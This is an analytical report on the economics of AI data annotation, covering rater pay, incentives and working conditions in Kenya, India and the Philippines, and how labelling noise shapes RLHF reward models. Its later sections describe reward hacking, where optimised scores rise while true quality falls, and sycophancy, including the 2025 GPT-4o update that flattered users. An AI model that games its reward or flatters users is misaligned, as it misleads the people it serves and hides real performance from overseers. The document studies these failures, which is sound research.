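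Raters can also adapt to the checks. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models a company that inspects a sample of work from an annotator who behaves strategically. Because of that behaviour, the company's chance of misjudging the work falls in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for n inspected items, which is much slower than the exponential fall expected otherwise. Halving that chance therefore takes nearly four times as many items. The paper recommends check items that have near-certain answers and look like ordinary ones. This is difficult with preference comparisons, because pairs with an obvious winner may stand out.

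Pay cuts alone don't change the break-even point. At 5 cents an item, the careful rater earns $1.50 and the hasty one $4.50, and haste still loses its advantage when the expected loss reaches two-thirds of the piece rate. But Horton and Chilton found that some workers aim for an earnings target. Someone who wants $12 a day and spends two minutes on each item needs four hours at 10 cents an item. At 5 cents, she has to work eight hours or halve her time per item, so a pay cut could make her hurry even though the relative reward for haste is the same.

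### A job worth keeping

An employer can also buy effort by paying more than a worker could expect elsewhere, which economists call an efficiency wage. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, workers are identical and dislike effort, and each either works properly or shirks. An employer cannot watch everyone, but it fires any shirker it catches. Workers put in the effort if

w ≥ z + e + e(a + b + r) / q

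Here w is the wage, z is income while unemployed, and e is the cost of effort to the worker, in money. The other letters are rates: a for finding a new job, b for losing the current one through no fault of her own, r for discounting the future, and q for being caught shirking.

Suppose effort costs an annotator $1 an hour and she has no income while unemployed. Jobs last 20 months on average, a new one takes five months to find, and the vendor catches a quarter of shirkers each month. With a discount rate of 1% a month, the vendor has to pay at least $2.04 an hour to get proper work. If an influx of applicants means a new job takes 20 months to find, the vendor only has to pay $1.44. Unemployment makes people more afraid to lose their jobs, so in this example the vendor can cut pay by 29% with no loss of effort.

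Short contracts raise the required wage, because a worker whose job will soon end anyway has less to lose. If the influx comes with three-month contracts, the wage rises to $2.57. Weak detection also raises it, and in the original case a vendor half as likely to notice carelessness would have to pay $3.08. Preference comparisons are harder to check than labels on street scenes, which is an argument for paying preference raters more.

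Dismissal from a platform is a weaker threat if the worker can register with another the same day. The threat also works only if both sides expect satisfactory work to lead to continued employment (MacLeod and Malcomson, 1989). It gives an annotator no reason to take care if she expects the project to end the next day however well she works.

### Learning a task for a short contract

Raters need to learn the client's rules as well as make an effort. In *Investment in Human Capital*, Becker (1962) distinguishes general training, which makes a worker more productive at many employers, from specific training, which is useful mainly to the employer that provides it. In a competitive market, workers pay for general training by accepting lower wages while they learn. Employers and workers may share the cost of specific training, but how willing they are depends on how long they expect the job to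 last.

Learning a client's long instruction document is mostly specific training, useful only for that client's work. Suppose a rater who could earn $3 an hour labelling spends 20 unpaid hours learning the document thoroughly, which costs her $60 in lost earnings. If she then completes 36 items an hour instead of 30, she earns an extra 60 cents an hour and needs 100 hours to recover the cost. She would recover it on a six-week full-time contract but not on a two-week one. If the training makes her more accurate but no faster, she never recovers the cost under a simple piece rate.

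Displaced workers may make the problem worse if they leave annotation as soon as office hiring recovers. An employer's power to set wages could partly offset this. Becker observes that when an employer has almost no competitors for its workers, nearly all training is specific to that employer, because the workers cannot take their skills elsewhere. The only labelling firm in a town might therefore pay badly and still train its staff well.

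### Why a larger pool could improve the labels

Displaced workers could label more accurately than current annotators, even if they tried no harder, because of the skills they bring. A former call-centre agent may have years of practice in following scripts, writing clear English and judging whether an answer satisfied a customer. Some of this experience is useful for comparing chatbot answers. Graduates whom software firms no longer hire may also find long instructions easier to follow than current annotators do.

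Vendors could also select more strictly. Suppose applicants' labelling accuracy follows a bell curve with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of five percentage points. A vendor with 100 vacancies and 200 applicants hires the better half, and if its entry test measures accuracy perfectly, the recruits average 84%. With 1,000 applicants it hires the top tenth, who average 88.8%. With a more realistic test, whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later accuracy, the averages would be 82% and 84.4%. The larger pool would still raise average accuracy by 2.4 points and reduce wrong labels by about 13%.

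The gain could disappear if the vendor cut pay so far that the best applicants went elsewhere. That is less likely if their other options have also worsened, as they would if AI reduced office hiring generally. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, people with few alternatives also have more reason to do a job well in order to keep it, provided the job lasts.

Good checks might keep work careful even when pay is low. In the piece-rate example, careful work can remain the better choice at 5 or 10 cents an item if the platform can impose a large enough expected loss on rushed work. Platforms can also reward accuracy with access to better-paid tasks, which avoids the false accusations that fines encourage and gives raters who earn that access a reason to stay careful so they don't lose it.

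An influx of educated workers came in 2018, when Venezuela's economy collapsed and hundreds of thousands of people turned to labelling images for self-driving cars. Schmidt (2019), in *Crowdsourced Production of AI Training Data*, studied the platforms they joined. One platform, Hive, grew from 100,000 to 300,000 workers in six months. On another, Spare5, about three-quarters of the workers were Venezuelan. Two longer-standing workers, in Brazil and Italy, reported that pay for some tasks had dropped from 5 cents to 2 and that there were fewer tasks to do. One of them saw her weekly income fall from $100 to $50.

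The newcomers came from a well-educated middle class. Schmidt interviewed three of them, a prospective dentist and two engineering students. The new specialist platforms promised clients at least 99% accuracy. They trained workers, tracked each person's accuracy and opened better-paid tasks to those who did well. Workers who left for a competitor lost the rank and qualifications they had built up, which gave them a reason to take care even without a contract.

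The pay cuts fit both predictions, while the training and selection fit the optimistic one. But Schmidt interviewed only five workers, most of them recommended by the platform, and the 99% was a guarantee to customers, not an independent measurement. The work was also mostly image labelling, where errors are much easier to find than in preference comparisons.

### Evidence that would separate the predictions

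Wage data cannot settle the question because both sides expect pay to fall. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of how accurately ordinary items were labelled before and after an influx of workers, with the same tasks and instructions. Experts would judge the labels without knowing which workers had produced them. Scores on check items could mislead. If those scores held steady while the experts found more mistakes in the ordinary items, workers would probably be taking more care with the items that affected their pay, as the multitask model predicts.

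Researchers would also need to separate the effect of pay on effort from its effect on who applies, because comparing a well-paid vendor with a badly paid one mixes the two. They could isolate effort by randomly varying pay among people already hired, and selection by holding pay constant and raising the pass mark on the entry test. Following recruits for several months would show whether the stronger ones stayed and whether longer contracts made them more accurate.

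If the pessimistic prediction is right, quality should fall most where checking is weakest, so preference comparisons should suffer more than drawing boxes around cars. If both got worse by the same amount, fatigue or bad instructions would be a more likely cause than the pay scheme. Experts would have to relabel only about 900 independent items from before the influx and 900 from after it for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 85% to 80%, at the usual 5% significance level.

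## How labelling errors pass into a trained model

If labelling accuracy fell from 85% to 80% after an influx of displaced workers, the trained model might barely change. The effect depends largely on whether the raters make different mistakes or the same ones.

### What a majority vote can correct

Suppose five raters each judge which of two answers is factually correct. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right, which has a probability of

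10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

There are 10 possible groups of three correct raters and 5 possible groups of four. The vote is right about 84% of the time, and with 15 raters it would be right 95% of the time.

Now suppose that on a fifth of the items all five raters believe the same misconception and choose the wrong answer. On the rest, each rater is independently right 87.5% of the time, so each rater's overall accuracy is still 70%. The majority gets only 79% of all items right, and even a thousand raters with the same misconception could not exceed 80%.

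Developers often buy just one label per comparison. Labels are then averaged during training, because one reward model has to fit many similar comparisons. Suppose 90% of careful raters would prefer the clearer of two explanations, but a random 30% of labels record the opposite choice. The clearer explanation still gets 66% of the labels (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). Its lead in score under the Bradley-Terry formula shrinks from 2.20 to 0.66, and would disappear only if half the labels were wrong.

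### How much random error training tolerates

Experiments mostly agree with this arithmetic. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), each extra 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered performance by less than 10 points when fewer than 30% of labels were wrong. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model somewhat with 45% of labels wrong, but made it worse when the labels were completely random.

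Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, worked out when to expect this tolerance. If a model's internal representations clearly separate the two kinds of answer, and there is enough data, its error can stay near zero until almost half the labels are wrong. If the separation is poor, the data needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the share of wrong labels. By that formula, 40% wrong labels require at least 16 times as much data as 10%. When Im and Li trained language models on two sets of preferences, accuracy held up better on the more clearly separated set. Labelling errors affected a smaller model most.

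Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters, so they knew the "true" score of every answer. They trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. Adding random errors changed 33.6% of the labels, yet the best achievable improvement still grew with the amount of data in much the same way as it did without the errors. The added errors were common when two answers were about equally good and rare when one was much better, whereas tired raters might make more serious mistakes.

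In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons that crowdworkers made for Anthropic, after swapping a share of the labels at random. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's average gap in score between chosen and rejected answers, and swapping 33% halved the larger model's. But accuracy hardly moved. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 points, so anyone who checked only accuracy could easily miss the problem.

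The swaps also made the smaller model rely more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. Random mistakes by raters can therefore strengthen a consistent bias in the model, because superficial cues matter more when the labels carry less information.

Wu swapped labels in data that already contained errors. Estimates of the share of unreliable labels in HH-RLHF range from about 25%, a figure Im and Li cite, to 39% in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026). If a quarter were wrong to begin with, swapping 16% at random would raise the share of wrong labels to about a third. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), a reward model trained on a more reliable part of the dataset led to better results, so even tolerable errors make results worse.

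Errors do much more damage when they consistently reverse close calls. When Wu swapped a random 30% of labels, the smaller reward model reversed its ranking on 20% of test pairs. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores, the model reversed its ranking on 40%, almost as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random. A group of raters who shared a bias on close calls could do more harm than a much larger group of careless raters.

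### If strain shifts preferences

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that psychological strain could cause such a bias. They suggest that strained raters may favour answers that immediately validate a person's feelings and postpone practical advice.

Take two answers to a distressed user, A and B, where A is the more validating one. Let p be the probability that an unstrained rater prefers A. Raters make a fraction f of the labels under strain, which raises the probability by d. The average probability is then

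(1 − f) × p + f × (p + d) = p + f × d

If raters make 20% of the labels under strain (f = 0.2) and strain shifts their preferences by 15 percentage points (d = 0.15), the average moves by 3 points. A pair that would have split 50–50 now splits 53–47.

The reward model converts this split into a difference in scores. Turning the Bradley-Terry formula round gives

a − b = ln(P / (1 − P))

where P is the probability that A wins. At 50% the difference is zero, and at 53% it is about 0.12.

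The last step is optimisation. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the language model moves away from its starting point, so that it doesn't change too much in pursuit of a high score. In the idealised solution, an extra score difference of 0.12 multiplies the odds of answer A against answer B by

exp(0.12 / penalty strength)

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do not specify the penalty strength. If it is 0.1, the odds of the validating answer rise by a factor of exp(1.2), or about 3.3. A model that would otherwise have given the two answers equally often would then give the validating one 77% of the time.

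| Penalty strength | Odds multiplied by | Share of validating answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |

With a penalty strength of 1, the model simply reproduces the raters' 53%. Weaker penalties exaggerate it.

Optimisation also amplifies sound preferences, which limits the harm. Suppose 70% of unstrained raters prefer B because it is more accurate, and strain lowers the overall share to 67%. With a penalty strength of 0.1, a model that started with even odds would still favour B by more than 1,000 to one. A 3-point shift matters mainly when raters are almost evenly split, as they might be on questions of tone.

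### Why 1,000 raters can count as 48

Raters in the same office may also make similar choices because they share instructions, managers and working conditions. Their labels then contain less independent information than the headcount suggests. With N raters in equal clusters of n people, and a correlation of ρ within each cluster, the effective sample size is

N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, this is 1,000 / 20.9, or about 48.

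Correlation between raters makes the shift harder to detect, but in the example the shift is 3 points whether the raters are independent or closely correlated. If each rater judges one evenly split pair, the margin of error is about 3 points for 1,000 independent raters and 14 points for an effective sample of 48.

Hiring more raters in the same office hardly improves the estimate. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, even a very large office provides no more information than ten independent raters. Spreading the work across more offices would make the estimate more precise, but if conditions were equally stressful everywhere, the shift that stress causes in the ratings would remain.

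### Testing the idea

All these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that strain alters preference labels. They base the idea partly on reports of strain among data workers, mostly content moderators.

An experiment by Wu suggests that people's preferences between AI answers can be weakly held. Fifty participants compared pairs of answers and explained some of their choices. In 200 cases, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They noticed only 9% of these switches, and some justified the rejected answer in detail. But Wu did not test whether strain would have changed their original choices.

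Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that anyone with access to a chatbot could carry out. It has 200 prompts, with 50 in each of four groups:

- grief, abuse and other trauma
- loneliness and lost relationships
- neutral questions and tasks
- cases on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal

The auditor collects at least five answers to each prompt and measures how early and how often the answers validate the user's feelings, and how much practical advice they give. If the chatbot is equally warm on every subject, it probably learned a generally friendly tone. If the strain hypothesis is right, intense validation should be concentrated in answers to distressed users, with little change on neutral questions, and there should be fewer refusals in the borderline cases.

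The proposed pilot would compare three successive training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open language model. The comparison would show whether the measurements work. It would not show whether strained raters caused any difference between the stages, because OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the model's newly generated comparisons and because a developer might train a chatbot to comfort distressed users on purpose.

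They also predict that raters will increasingly prefer validating answers as their exposure to disturbing content grows, and testing this would provide better evidence. The test requires vendors' records of what each rater saw and chose. If a rater's choices stayed stable after accounting for changes in topic, model and instructions, the hypothesis would be much weaker. An experiment that randomly varied working conditions would be better still, but deliberately distressing raters would raise ethical problems.

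### Optimising against a flawed reward model

Optimisation can also exploit errors in the reward model that don't correspond to anything raters prefer. In over-optimisation, the reward model's scores keep rising while the real quality of the answers stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2023, using a large reward model in place of human judgement. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, true quality first rose roughly with the square root of the distance between the optimised model and the original, then declined.

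*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives an extreme example from legal reasoning. The researchers trained a model on a reward for surface features of its answers. That reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the two averaged 1.02 and 0.03 respectively. The experiment shows how far the two rewards can diverge, but not how often this happens with human labels, because the researchers designed the training reward to favour surface features.

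More labels allow more optimisation, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad and colleagues found that the largest achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation risks raising the score without improving the answers. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the maximum gain by only about 41% in this simplified form. Beyond a certain point a developer might do better to pay for more accurate labels than for more of them, although the study did not compare the two.

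The size of the reward model's worst errors also matters. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation remains useful when extreme differences in real quality are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become more common, optimisation first stops helping and then does harm. Consistent errors are also especially risky if the language model can easily produce more of what the reward model overvalues, such as longer answers.

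Wu tested this by having reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The reward model trained with half its labels swapped chose no better than chance when its choices were scored with the model trained on the original labels. Yet its own scores for the answers it chose kept rising as it had more to choose from, so a developer who tracked only those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar decline with direct preference optimisation, which does not use a separate reward model.

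### Raters and flattery

Researchers have studied flattery, which they call sycophancy, more closely than the supposed effects of strain. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses cases where a user states a false belief and the model can either agree or correct it. The reward model learns which answer to favour from comparisons of the two. In the simplest version of the analysis, its preference depends on the average of the log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer.

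A few strong preferences can therefore outweigh many weak ones. Nine pairs in which 55% of raters prefer agreement count for less than one pair in which 90% prefer the correction. Raters who know the subject well enough to firmly reject a false answer could have a large influence, even as a minority of the workforce.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a user who suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the best-scoring response from a larger set made agreeing responses more common on these questions and less common on the others, where the reward model favoured corrections.

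Raters might prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kind, or because they share the user's misconception. If they share it, asking them to be more careful won't help. Shapira and colleagues suspect that flattery is worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, but did not test this.

Reward models can also turn a slight preference into a strong one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that when only one of two answers in the training data contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. Reward models trained on that data disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the test pairs that differed mainly in jargon. The reward models favoured flattery about as often as people did, but AI models used as judges chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for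 people. Replacing human raters with AI could therefore make flattery worse.

Other evidence suggests that raters' general preference for agreement is weak. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked how often people chose the more agreeable of two answers in three datasets. The table gives the percentage of comparisons where the chosen answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage where it was less agreeable. The last column covers only cases where the user had made an invalid claim about morality or relationships.

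| Dataset | Who chose | All comparisons | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had a fact right. On the invalid claims, website users favoured agreement much more than crowdworkers did. The datasets contain different conversations and instructions, so this is not a clean comparison of the two groups, but it is still evidence against blaming paid raters in general for flattery.

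Even a weak preference could matter after optimisation. In the HH-RLHF pairs where one answer was more agreeable, people chose that answer 59% of the time. If a reward model attributed this entirely to agreeableness, optimising against it with a penalty strength of 0.1 would multiply the odds of an agreeable answer by about 35. This estimate is probably far too high, because some of the agreeable answers must have won for other reasons.

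The best-known failure involved users' ratings. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a small trial seemed to like it. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April.

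## Surveys and audits of pay, hours and targets in Kenya, India and the Philippines

Both the economic models and the strain hypothesis depend on assumptions about data workers' pay and workload. Surveys, company assessments and employment records can test those assumptions, but far more of this evidence exists for Kenya than for India or the Philippines.

### Kenya

Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya in December 2025 for *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*. They sent a ten-question form through a messaging channel run by a data workers' collective, and did not pay respondents. Most respondents were between 20 and 40, and 85 had done data work for at least four years. Labelling was the most common task (120 people), followed by content moderation (67). Only 33 had done the task closest to preference comparison, which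 was checking user preferences, for example in chatbots.

The most common pay range was $200 to $300 a month before tax, and 62 people earned less than $200. About half the sample worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Someone at the midpoint of both ranges would earn about $1.15 an hour.

Graphic content was common. Eighty-nine respondents had seen it at work, 60 of them daily. Wilson and colleagues found no consistent link between exposure and pay, even after accounting for hours and experience. A sample of this size could miss a small bonus for disturbing work, but probably not a large one. When asked which large technology companies they had worked for directly, 51 people chose OpenAI, but this result looks doubtful because many of them had probably done OpenAI's work through a vendor.

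WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) gives preliminary results from a smaller survey that the wage-research organisation ran with Kenya's Data Labelers Association. The 57 respondents were about 27 years old on average, and most had a bachelor's degree. In the previous month, men earned an average of 26,107 shillings (about $202) from their main employer or platform, and women 21,850 shillings (about $169).

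After adjusting for hours, WageIndicator found that 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, although no minimum wage legally covers their work. The women's average pay was still lower. Some men had worked very long hours, up to 229 paid hours in a month, and a few of them may have raised the men's average while earning little per hour.

Far fewer respondents earned a living income. WageIndicator's benchmark, the Living Tariff, covers the cost of living plus expenses self-employed workers pay themselves, such as insurance and internet access. Two in ten men and no women reached it.

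Fairwork (2025), a project of the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, assessed conditions at Sama. It scores companies out of ten and awards a point only when it finds enough evidence that they meet a standard. In 2023 Sama first scored zero, then five after it promised 24 changes. In 2025 it scored three, partly because Fairwork could not confirm that Sama had made seven of those changes. Sama did not let the researchers visit its sites or survey its whole staff, so they interviewed 32 workers found through unions, other researchers and a public call.

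In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest Kenyan salary to 30,805 shillings a month, about $238. At 45 hours a week, that is $1.22 an hour. Fairwork confirmed that Sama paid workers on time and above the legal minimum, but not that it paid a living wage. Sama said it used the Anker method, which estimates what a worker's family needs for a basic but decent life. However, Sama left dependants out of the food costs, and food is usually the largest expense in a poor household.

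### What the contracts contain

Employment records are a useful check on what workers remember. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026), Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues helped five former moderators in Kenya and Nigeria request their records from Sama and Teleperformance, a large French outsourcing company. The requests relied on the European Union's data protection law, which can cover people elsewhere if their employer sends data through Europe. Both companies initially argued that the law did not apply. After several months, four of the workers had a contract or a letter setting out their terms.

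Teleperformance had offered two of them 30,000 and 36,000 shillings a month, or about $1.19 and $1.43 an hour at 45 hours a week and the 2025 exchange rate. The two Sama moderators each received 60,000 shillings a month including an allowance, or about $2.38 an hour, nearly twice Sama's 2025 salary floor. This suggests some moderation contracts paid more than ordinary annotation, even though Wilson and colleagues found no general link between exposure and pay.

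The worker who earned 36,000 shillings had one of the mixed jobs the moderators' union had described, answering calls for companies such as the online retailer Zalando and moderating content. Teleperformance's contracts let managers change workers' duties at their own discretion.

The contracts set weeks of 45 to 48 hours, with more if the business required it, and Sama's allowed the company to demand the extra time without extra pay. Both employers offered bonuses of up to 20% of gross monthly pay for meeting targets that the contracts did not specify. Sama's confidentiality agreements lasted five years after a worker left and were broad enough to cover working hours and performance standards.

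A questionnaire that Pidoux and colleagues distributed through the African moderators' union suggests that long hours were common. Of the 81 respondents, 78 were moderators and 67 were out of work when they answered. Of the 61 who gave their contracted hours, 27 had contracts for more than eight hours a day, but 38 of 62 said they actually worked more than eight. The most common pay range was $251 to $500 a month. Of the 63 who described problems at work, 40 mentioned unclear expectations and guidelines. Higher pay would not correct labelling errors that arise because workers don't understand the rules.

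### India

The Indian evidence comes mostly from employers, trade bodies and reporters' interviews. Assuming a 48-hour week, entry-level workers at Objectways earn $1.01 to $1.25 an hour, and the annotators in Noida earn Rs 48 to Rs 72. India's minimum wages vary by state and skill level, so a fair comparison with them would also require each worker's grade and actual hours.

Experts told GIZ that platforms in South Asia widely misclassify data workers as independent contractors, which excludes them from minimum-wage protection and social security. The housewife in Chennai receives 250 rupees for an hour of household video, at least three times the hourly pay in Noida. But she is paid for footage, so time she spends preparing or repeating a recording lowers her real hourly rate.

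Late payment also occurs in preference comparison work. An Indian worker on the platform Outlier, quoted by AlgorithmWatch, spent about five hours a day for three days comparing pairs of AI answers. The first payment, around $5, had not arrived after a week. One person's experience does not show how common late payment is, but it shows that even the labels that most directly shape chatbots can come from people unsure whether they will be paid.

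NASSCOM found that most staff at Indian annotation firms come from outside the largest cities. The share of women is less certain, because press reports about rural women annotators do not establish how many there are. New groups may also be joining the workforce. GIZ reports that in September 2025 Uber began a trial in 12 Indian cities that let its drivers earn money from labelling and other digital tasks. Former office workers who took up labelling would then compete with drivers for the simplest tasks.

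Targets are even harder to document than pay. Wilson and colleagues cite interviews with annotators in India and Madagascar who described constant surveillance and rising productivity demands. These descriptions match accounts from Kenya but do not show how many items Indian annotators have to finish in an hour.

### The Philippines

The most detailed evidence from the Philippines is about Appen, an annotation company founded in Australia. Fairwork (2025) assessed its centre in Cavite, near Manila, which employed about 1,400 people. Between November 2024 and February 2025, 129 of them completed a survey and 14 gave interviews. Appen emailed the invitation to all staff at the centre and posted it on noticeboards, so the survey did not rely on labour groups to find participants, as the Kenyan surveys did.

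Workers at the centre earned 16,223 pesos a month, or about $278, including allowances. Their basic pay was 644 pesos a day, 15% above the regional minimum of 560. Allowances brought this to 743 pesos, or $1.59 an hour over eight hours. Even so, 57% of respondents said they worried about covering living costs always or most of the time.

Fairwork did not find enough evidence that Appen paid a living wage. Appen's managers argued that the benchmark, which comes from the Philippine research group IBON, was meant for a whole family's income. IBON told Fairwork to apply it to each earner, because nobody could reliably estimate how many people in each family had jobs. If two adults in a family work, Appen's interpretation halves what each has to earn to meet the benchmark.

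Staff who earn more than the minimum wage may still not have a steady income. When a client has no work for Appen, the company can put staff on unpaid "mandatory time off". Managers said this usually lasts no more than a week, though one annotator said she had waited months. A week without pay cuts a month's earnings to about 12,500 pesos, slightly more than the 12,200 a minimum-wage worker would earn in a full month.

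Freelancers on platforms report worse problems. In 2023 the Washington Post interviewed 36 current and former workers on Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI. All but two said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for finished work, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Scale AI creating race to the bottom*. Workers often earned far less than the legal minimum wage, which was then $6 to $10 a day depending on the region. Scale replied that late or interrupted payments were "exceedingly rare".

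The news site Rappler put earnings from Scale's work at 341 to 568 pesos a day, compared with a minimum wage of 573 to 610 pesos in Metro Manila. Rappler's earnings figure may be wrong, because it converts to almost exactly $6 to $10, the range the Post gave for the minimum wage. If someone mistook the minimum wage for what workers earned, actual earnings were probably lower.

In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva cites a 2025 report in which Philippine workers who labelled data for Google's self-driving car division again said Scale paid them less than the minimum. Scale told Silva that its contributors are independent contractors who choose their own hours, and that safeguards keep their earnings at or above local minimum wages. It made a similar statement about hourly rates to the news agency AFP (2025).

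Scale and its workers may be counting different hours. If about a third of workers' time is unpaid, as in the 2022 study quoted by AlgorithmWatch, someone who earned 20% more than the minimum wage during paid hours would earn about 80% of it over all the hours they worked. To settle the dispute, Scale would have to publish both the paid time and the total time workers spend on its platform.

Problems with pay go well beyond one company. Fairwork (2025) also assessed 16 online work platforms, not all of which specialise in AI data, and found evidence at only four that most workers earned the local minimum. Remotasks was not one of those four. Fairwork withholds a point whenever the evidence is insufficient, so some of the other platforms may also have met this standard. More direct evidence comes from its survey of more than 750 workers in 100 countries, of whom 31% had gone unpaid for some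 work and 38% had been paid late, according to Workplace Insight's *Online gig economy is failing*.

### An hour's pay

The table shows the main figures converted to dollars an hour. Where a source does not give weekly hours, the conversion is based on an assumed 45 hours for Kenya and 48 for India.

| Workers | Reported monthly pay | Weekly hours | Dollars an hour | Legal minimum | Living wage |
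|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya: most common ranges among 134 workers | $200–300 | 40–60 | 0.77–1.73 | not compared | not compared |
| Kenya: average man in the survey of 57 | KSh 26,107 | 45 (assumed) | 1.04 | 72% of men reached it | about 20% of men reached it |
| Kenya: average woman in the survey of 57 | KSh 21,850 | 45 (assumed) | 0.87 | 94% of women reached it | no women reached it |
| Kenya: lowest salary at Sama | KSh 30,805 | 45 (assumed) | 1.22 | above | below |
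| India: entry-level staff at Objectways | $210–260 | 48 (assumed) | 1.01–1.25 | not compared | not compared |
| Philippines: staff at Appen's centre | ₱16,223 | 40 | 1.59 | above | not shown |

American contractors earned about $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT, while Kenyans doing similar work for the same company earned less than $2, according to reports that GIZ cites.

Rating a dataset the size of Llama 2's takes roughly 140,000 hours, which would cost $168,000 in wages at $1.20 an hour. Doubling the raters' pay would cost a developer another $168,000, before the vendor's margin.

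### How vendors enforce speed

Targets vary widely between tasks. A manager told Pidoux and colleagues that he had to enforce a quota of 50 tasks a day, which allows just under ten minutes for each in an eight-hour shift. One of Appen's annotators tagged thousands of images a day. If she tagged 3,000 in a shift of the same length, she would have just under ten seconds for each.

On some projects, Appen also measured "tool time", the time workers spent submitting tasks, and began to count them as idle after two minutes without activity. Some projects required eight hours of tool time before workers qualified for their 30-minute paid break. One annotator told Fairwork that she and her colleagues clicked each other's mice so they could go to the toilet. Another said managers expected overtime when people missed their tool time, even if the cause was a power cut.

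Two minutes without a click may well mean that an image tagger has stopped working. But a careful rater comparing two 400-word chatbot answers needs more than three minutes to read them at an ordinary pace, and would look idle unless scrolling counted as activity. If a vendor used this measure for preference comparisons, it would reward raters for choosing before they had finished reading. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this problem when an employer can measure how much workers produce but not how carefully they work.

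Sama now calculates daily targets automatically from a team's average performance. It told Fairwork that this would keep targets achievable within normal working hours. But if the target equals the average, roughly half of a typical team will miss it. When the slower workers hurry to catch up, the average rises, and so does the next target. Sama could prevent this rise by fixing the target for the length of a project or basing it on how long careful work takes.

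Vendors also set accuracy targets, which were often very strict, with some employers requiring 98% or 99%. Workers told GIZ's researchers they had only seconds for each item and queues of hundreds or thousands of cases per shift. Those who missed the accuracy target could lose bonuses that made up 50% to 70% of their total pay. The contracts from Sama and Teleperformance, by contrast, capped bonuses at 20% of gross salary, or about 17% of total pay. Written contracts are firmer evidence than interviews, but these came from only four people, and other employers may well rely more on bonuses.

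High accuracy targets do not necessarily produce accurate labels. Suppose a tenth of the posts in a moderator's queue are borderline cases, on which two careful reviewers agree only 70% of the time. A moderator who made no mistakes on the other posts would still match the quality checker on only 97% of all posts. To reach 98%, she would have to learn how the checker usually decides, whether or not she agreed. Everyone that checker reviewed would have the same incentive, so their labels could become more consistent but also share a bias. Appen has since made it easier for staff to appeal against quality audits, which might help if the people hearing appeals are independent of the original checker.

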